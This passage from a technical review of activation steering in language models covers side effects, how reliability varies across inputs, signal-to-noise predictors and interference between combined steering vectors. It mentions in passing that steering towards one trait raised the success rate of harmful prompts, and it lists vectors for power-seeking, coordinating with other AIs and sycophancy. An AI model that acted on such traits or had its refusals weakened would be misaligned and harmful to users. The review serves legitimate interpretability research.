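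Dividing the target effect by the side effects doesn't solve this problem. Suppose two methods both have a side effect equal to 0.1 times the square of the target effect. If researchers steer with the first until the target changes by 1, the side effect is 0.1 and the ratio is 10. If they steer with the second until the target changes by 2, the side effect is 0.4 and the ratio is 5. The first method looks twice as selective only because the researchers steered less strongly with it. The same problem could affect the ratios in SteeringSafety.

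*Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas, 2026) reports the closest existing test. Its method encodes the queries of attention heads with a sparse autoencoder, then adjusts the latents step by step until they resemble the average latents of examples with the wanted attribute. With an otherwise identical autoencoder trained without a sparsity penalty, the internal state drifted up to 4.9 times as much as with the sparse one, at similar progress towards the target.

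This result favours sparse representations, but it concerns internal changes, and larger internal changes don't always produce larger changes in behaviour. The method can also adjust many latents at once, so the result may not apply to steering with one or a few. The comparison was with another autoencoder, not a difference-in-means vector.

Ong and colleagues' matrix offers a simple way to run the missing comparison between the side effects of SAE latents and dense vectors. Dividing Mᵢⱼ by Mᵢᵢ gives the change in behaviour j for each point of change in the target. If a vector raises its target by 0.5 points per unit of strength and humour by 0.1, it adds 0.2 points of humour for each point of the target. Researchers could add rows for SAE latents that reliably produce some of the same behaviours, then compare their ratios with those of the dense vectors. Side effects may not grow linearly,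 so researchers should also compare them at a few matched levels of the target.

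## Whether steering holds across inputs and in combination

Ong and colleagues averaged each effect over 96 prompts, and an average can hide many failures. If a vector raises a score by 1 on 70% of prompts and lowers it by 1 on the rest, the average still rises by 0.4. Anyone who deploys the vector needs to know how often it has the opposite effect, and whether it still works alongside other vectors.

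### Inputs on which steering backfires

Tan and colleagues (2024) tested difference-in-means vectors on a wide range of behaviours. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) summarises their results: many behaviours did not respond at any layer or strength, and some were "anti-steerable", meaning the vector had the opposite of its intended effect. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) reports that a vector's success often depended more on the examples used to build it than on the model. Braun and colleagues (2025) found that steering Llama models works better when individual activations line up with the steering direction.

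The simplest reason for a vector to backfire is that it was built from poor examples. If the wanted answer in a set of multiple-choice examples is usually option A, the vector will contain a preference for A as well as the behaviour. Suppose the behaviour raises the wanted answer's score by 1 and the preference raises option A's score by 1.5. Relative to the other option, the wanted answer's score then rises by 2.5 when it is A and falls by 0.5 when it is B. Tan's group found that accidental biases contributed substantially to the effect of steering on individual inputs.

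A concept may also lie along different directions in different contexts. Suppose extraversion lies along (1, 0) in the 80% of examples that are about parties, and along (−0.5, 0.87) in the 20% about public speaking. Steering with the average, about (0.7, 0.17), raises extraversion by 0.7 at parties but lowers it by 0.2 in public speaking. Collecting more examples in the same proportions would not help. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) reports results that fit this pattern. Its vectors for the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) detected the traits well, but their steering effects depended strongly on context, perhaps because each trait combines many different habits. SteerScope's vectors similarly lost some of their effect outside English.

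Finally, the vector might capture the concept correctly but also affect an overlapping concept that works against it on some inputs. Only this failure results from entanglement inside the model.

### Two studies that disagree

Two studies disagree about whether the distance between activations with and without a behaviour helps predict, before steering, whether a vector will work.

Bas and Novak steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, from using double spaces to imitating Marie Curie. They found no link between separation and success (r = −0.045, R² = 0.002). Bhattarai and Alhanai used 38 datasets and six models, and measured separation as a signal-to-noise ratio:

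SNR = ‖μ‖² / (T⁺ + T⁻)

Here μ is the difference-in-means vector, and T⁺ and T⁻ are the total variances of the activations within the two sets. This ratio's correlation with steerability ranged from 0.69 to 0.82, depending on the model. Controlling for either the dataset or the layer left the correlation across all models at 0.74.

| | Bas and Novak | Bhattarai and Alhanai |
|---|---|---|
| Separation | Size of the difference between the sets | Size of the difference relative to the spread within the sets |
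| Success | Level of the trait in free text, scored by a judge | Change in preference for the wanted multiple-choice answer per unit of strength |
| Cases | 50 behaviours, one layer of one model | 38 datasets, several layers of six models |

The spread matters because researchers estimate μ from a limited number of examples. With n independent examples in each set, the estimated vector's squared length is about ‖μ‖² + (T⁺ + T⁻)/n, and its cosine similarity with the true difference is about

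1/√(1 + 1/(n·SNR))

Suppose two behaviours each have a true difference of length 10, but the total variance is 100 for the first and 10,000 for the second. With 100 examples per set, the first estimate has length 10 and a cosine of 0.995 with the true difference, while the second has length 14 and a cosine of 0.71. The second estimate is less accurate, but its greater length makes the sets look better separated. This could explain why Bas and Novak found, to their surprise, that the difference between the sets shrank as they added examples, even though steering improved.

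Their measure of success, the final level of a behaviour, is also a problem because it ignores how strongly the model shows that behaviour without steering. Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONA*, steered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct towards ten personality traits and had a judge score each from 0 to 100. Steering raised dependability from 93.5 to 93.7 and carelessness from 2.8 to 83.8. Judged by final score, steering worked better for dependability, although it raised that score by only 0.2 points. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) reports similar contrasts among 53 traits. In one model, steering made answers 42 points more hyperbolic but no more respectful, because they were already respectful without it.

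Some of Bas and Novak's targets may also be impossible to achieve with a steering vector, however well it is estimated. For imitating public figures, steering scored 51 and prompting scored 89. A model imitating Marie Curie has to recall facts about her life, and adding a constant vector may not help it do that.

Bhattarai and Alhanai's correlation may be too high for a different reason. They measure the effect of adding multiples of μ, so a longer μ usually has a larger effect, and it also increases the SNR. Effect and SNR would therefore correlate somewhat even if longer vectors did not point in better directions. Bhattarai and Alhanai also tested only multiple-choice answers, where steering can succeed without producing usable text.

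The two results are probably compatible, because raw distance poorly predicts the level of a trait in free text, while distance relative to spread (the SNR) predicts changes in multiple-choice preferences well. To test whether the SNR also predicts steering's effect on free text, researchers could compute it for Bas and Novak's 50 behaviours, give the vectors equal length and measure the improvement over the unsteered model. Even if the SNR predicted the average effect well, it would not identify which individual inputs will backfire.

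### Noise, overlap and poor examples

Bhattarai and Alhanai also used synthetic data to ask why the SNR predicts steerability. They built activations of the form

x = αv₀ + β₁v₁ + β₂v₂ + …

where v₀ is the target feature, the other features act as noise, and only k of those are active at a time. They then computed a difference-in-means vector and compared it with v₀. The SNR had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the cosine between the two. Its correlation was only −0.33 with k, and −0.01 with the largest overlap between any two features. They conclude that the SNR probably predicts steerability because it reflects how well the vector has recovered the target direction, rather than how crowded the representation is.

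This is indirect evidence that weak steering comes from poor estimation rather than superposition. The simulation didn't include steering, so it can't show whether overlapping features make steering less reliable. It also assumes that the concept has a single direction, which excludes the extraversion problem.

As described, the noise features in this setup do not differ systematically between the positive and negative sets, so the setup also leaves out accidental associations. Suppose that every polite example is also longer, and that politeness and length have perpendicular directions, v₀ and v₁, of equal size. The estimated vector is then v₀ + v₁. Its cosine with the politeness direction is only 0.71, but the SNR is higher than it would be for politeness alone, because ‖μ‖² has doubled while the spread within the sets has not increased. A high SNR therefore means that the estimate is stable,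 but the vector may still contain more than one concept.

The evidence suggests that unreliable steering comes more from the examples than from entanglement. Tan's group traced much of the variation to the data, and more examples helped in Bas and Novak's experiments. The context-dependent personality vectors suggest that some concepts also need more than one direction. Entanglement better explains why a vector that changes the intended behaviour also changes others, a problem that grows when several vectors are applied at once.

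### Why summed vectors interfere

The simplest way to steer several attributes at once is to add their vectors together. In *ORBIT*, Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues (2026) found two problems with this in Llama-3.2-3B. First, the vectors can point in partly opposite directions, like those for concise and expert answers (cosine similarity −0.45), or partly similar ones, like those for casual and empathetic answers (0.46). Second, the vectors can differ in length, by a factor of up to 2.8 at one layer for a set of personality traits.

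If two steering vectors have length 1 and cosine similarity c, their sum has a component of 1 + c along each. The concise and expert vectors, with a cosine of −0.45, therefore keep 55% of their separate strength when added, while the casual and empathetic vectors, with a cosine of 0.46, rise to 146%. Unequal lengths can reverse the effect of the shorter vector. If a vector of length 1 had a cosine of −0.45 with one of length 2.8, their sum would have a component of 1 − 1.26 = −0.26 along the shorter vector, so steering towards both attributes would push against one of them. Giving both vectors the same length prevents this reversal when only two are combined, but the operator still has to adjust each vector's strength to account for the others.

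At each token, ORBIT checks which attributes the activation opposes and ignores the rest. It then rotates the part of the activation in the attributes' shared subspace towards a target direction, keeping its length the same, instead of adding a fixed sum of vectors. Ghasemi and colleagues report that it gives stronger and more balanced control than other training-free methods on two benchmarks and three models. But the target is still a weighted sum of the original vectors, so the method doesn't separate the attributes. Like conditional steering, it mainly controls where and how much each vector acts.

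Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time*, steer different traits at different layers. A vector trained on ordinary activations may fail once an earlier vector has changed them, so they train each new vector on a mixture of ordinary and already steered activations. They vary the strength of the earlier steering at random, which makes the new vector insensitive to it. This method could make Llama-3-8B more extraverted, less agreeable and more neurotic at once, while vectors trained separately made the text incoherent before the personality changed much. The method needs no list of the model's features, only examples of what the earlier steering does. The test limited answers to 20 tokens, so it may have missed problems that appear in longer text.

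### Related traits in PERSONA

Feng and colleagues simply add their vectors and describe the traits as approximately orthogonal, but several pairs are far from orthogonal. The cosine similarity is 0.75 between calm and dependable, and 0.64 between outgoing and careless. To see how much this matters, the researchers steered with the vector for nervousness and also measured carelessness. The vectors for these two traits have a cosine similarity of 0.60.

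| Steering | Nervous | Careless |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0 | 2.8 |
| Nervous vector, strength 1 | 45.6 | 10.5 |
| Nervous vector, strength 2 | 96.8 | 18.2 |

At strength 2, nervousness rose by 83.8 points and carelessness, the side effect, rose by 15.4, or 18% as much. At strength 1, the side effect was 24% of the main effect. In another test, steering towards compassion changed agreeableness about nine times as much as extraversion. These results are fairly selective for mixed vectors, but they cover only two pairs, neither of which is the most similar.

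The side effects were also additive. The inventive vector alone raised carelessness by 0.7 and the nervous vector alone by 7.7. Together they brought it to 11.2, exactly the baseline plus the two separate effects. Mueller and colleagues found the same kind of additivity for SAE latents, so neither sparse nor perpendicular directions seem to be necessary for additivity.

Steering towards inventiveness raised the success rate of harmful prompts from 25.3% to 29.8%, while steering towards its opposite lowered it to 20.5%. Measuring personality traits alone would have missed these changes. Feng and colleagues also report that general knowledge barely declines when a model chooses its own personality settings for each answer. But on the knowledge test it chose settings close to zero, so this result is weak evidence about how stronger steering affects general knowledge.

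### Forcing vectors to be perpendicular

Removing the overlap between steering vectors might reduce interference, but it can also weaken the steering. Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, tried this with the Big Five personality traits in Llama-3-8B, where extraversion and openness had a cosine similarity of 0.68. Making all the vectors perpendicular caused a "substantial drop in steering efficacy", so they separated only pairs with a similarity above 0.5.

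Their explanation is that related traits share meaning the model needs to respond coherently. Geometry alone would also cause some loss. Removing the openness direction from the extraversion vector and restoring the original length gives a vector whose cosine with the original is √(1 − 0.68²) = 0.73. A push of the same size therefore moves the activation only 73% as far along the original extraversion vector, and removing the other three traits lowers this further. A stronger push could compensate but might damage the text. The reason to want perpendicular vectors was that they might work better in combination, but the researchers steered only one trait at a time and so did not test this.

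In October 2026, Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, changed the coordinates instead of the vectors. They write an activation as

x = z₁u₁ + z₂u₂ + r

where u₁ and u₂ are the original trait vectors and r is perpendicular to both. They then set z₁ and z₂ to the wanted values. Setting one coordinate leaves the other unchanged, even when the vectors overlap heavily. In Llama 2 7B Chat, for example, the vectors for seeking power and for coordinating with other AIs had a cosine similarity of 0.87.

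They measured interference as the standard deviation of one trait's multiple-choice score when they varied the strength of another trait. The table compares the average for closely related traits with the result for wealth-seeking when they varied myopia, a preference for immediate reward. The vectors for wealth-seeking and myopia are almost perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.03.

| Method | Related traits | Wealth-seeking, with myopia varied |
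|---|---|---|
| Adding the vectors | 1.51 | 0.57 |
| Setting the position along each vector, measured trait first | 0.98 | 0.23 |
| Setting the position along each vector, measured trait last | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Setting the new coordinates | 0.83 | 0.22 |

Interference falls by almost half for related traits, but it falls by even more for wealth-seeking and myopia, which hardly need separating. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from setting a value instead of adding a fixed amount. The algebra supports this, because adding α to z₁ gives x + αu₁, which is ordinary steering. For related traits, setting positions in the original directions protects the trait set last but disturbs the other, and interference averages 0.67 over the two orders. The new coordinates remove the dependence on order but don't lower this average.

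The coordinates can't remove all interference, because they separate features in the description of the activation but not necessarily in what later layers respond to. Suppose r = 0 and someone sets power-seeking to 1 and coordination to 0. The activation is then u₁, whose reading along the coordination vector is still 0.87. If a later layer uses that reading, it will respond as though coordination were high. Cancelling the reading would require a push about twice as long as u₁, as in the response-matrix correction.

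Ogasawara and colleagues wanted a model that is warm towards a patient in therapy but doesn't agree with everything the patient says. Before steering, the model preferred the sycophantic answer 85% of the time and the warm one 61.5%. Steering against sycophancy lowered these figures to 46% and 26.5%. When the researchers also steered towards warmth, the warm figure rose only to 30% with added vectors and 43% with the new coordinates, and the sycophantic figure rose to 51.5% with both methods. Even the better method left the model less warm than it was before any steering. The researchers suspect this happened because few of the examples in their data were warm without also being sycophantic. If so, changing the coordinates can't make up for the missing examples.

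### Perpendicular vectors with overlapping effects

Vectors that are nearly perpendicular from the start can interfere too. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) describes five vectors for traits of an AI agent, including autonomy, persistence and willingness to use tools. No two had a cosine similarity above 0.086, but steering with one still affected other traits. The paper concludes that the different vectors produced the same general change in how the model acts as an agent. This happened even though the vectors were also fairly sparse, with 48 of 16,384 SAE latents accounting for half of the autonomy vector's squared length.

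This can happen when two behaviours have the same responses in the response matrix. If both respond according to (1, 1), for example, the perpendicular vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) each change both behaviours equally. The angle between the vectors doesn't matter, because both behaviours respond to the same combination of them.

Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026), in *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, also doubt that personality traits can be fully independent. They compared vectors from two models under conditions ranging from no constraint to strict orthonormality, which makes all vectors perpendicular and equal in length. They conclude that the traits occupy a "slightly coupled subspace", which limits independent control.

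Checking vectors in pairs can miss a vector's dependence on a whole group. For example, (u₁ + u₂ + u₃ + u₄)/2, built from four perpendicular unit vectors, has a cosine of 0.5 with each. Removing any one of them leaves 87% of its length, but removing all four leaves nothing. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) reports a similar pattern for vectors that change how a model describes its attitude to risk. Vectors built from risk dispositions kept 72% of their effect on average when the researchers removed one other family of self-report vectors at a time, but only 7% when they removed all the others together. Vectors that changed the model's choices kept 92% of their effect after mutual removal.

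One workaround is to extract a direction for the combination itself instead of combining separate vectors, as *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) does. This could capture interactions that a sum would miss, but each new combination needs its own direction.

Disentangled controls could save the most work when several are combined, but they are not essential if the effects of mixed vectors add up, as in PERSONA. When the effects don't add up, every combination needs testing, and using features that look separate may not help. For example, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's three SAE latents were harmless when steered one at a time but damaged unrelated answers when steered together. Combinations of orthogonal vectors still need testing, because the vectors' effects on the model's behaviour have to be separate.
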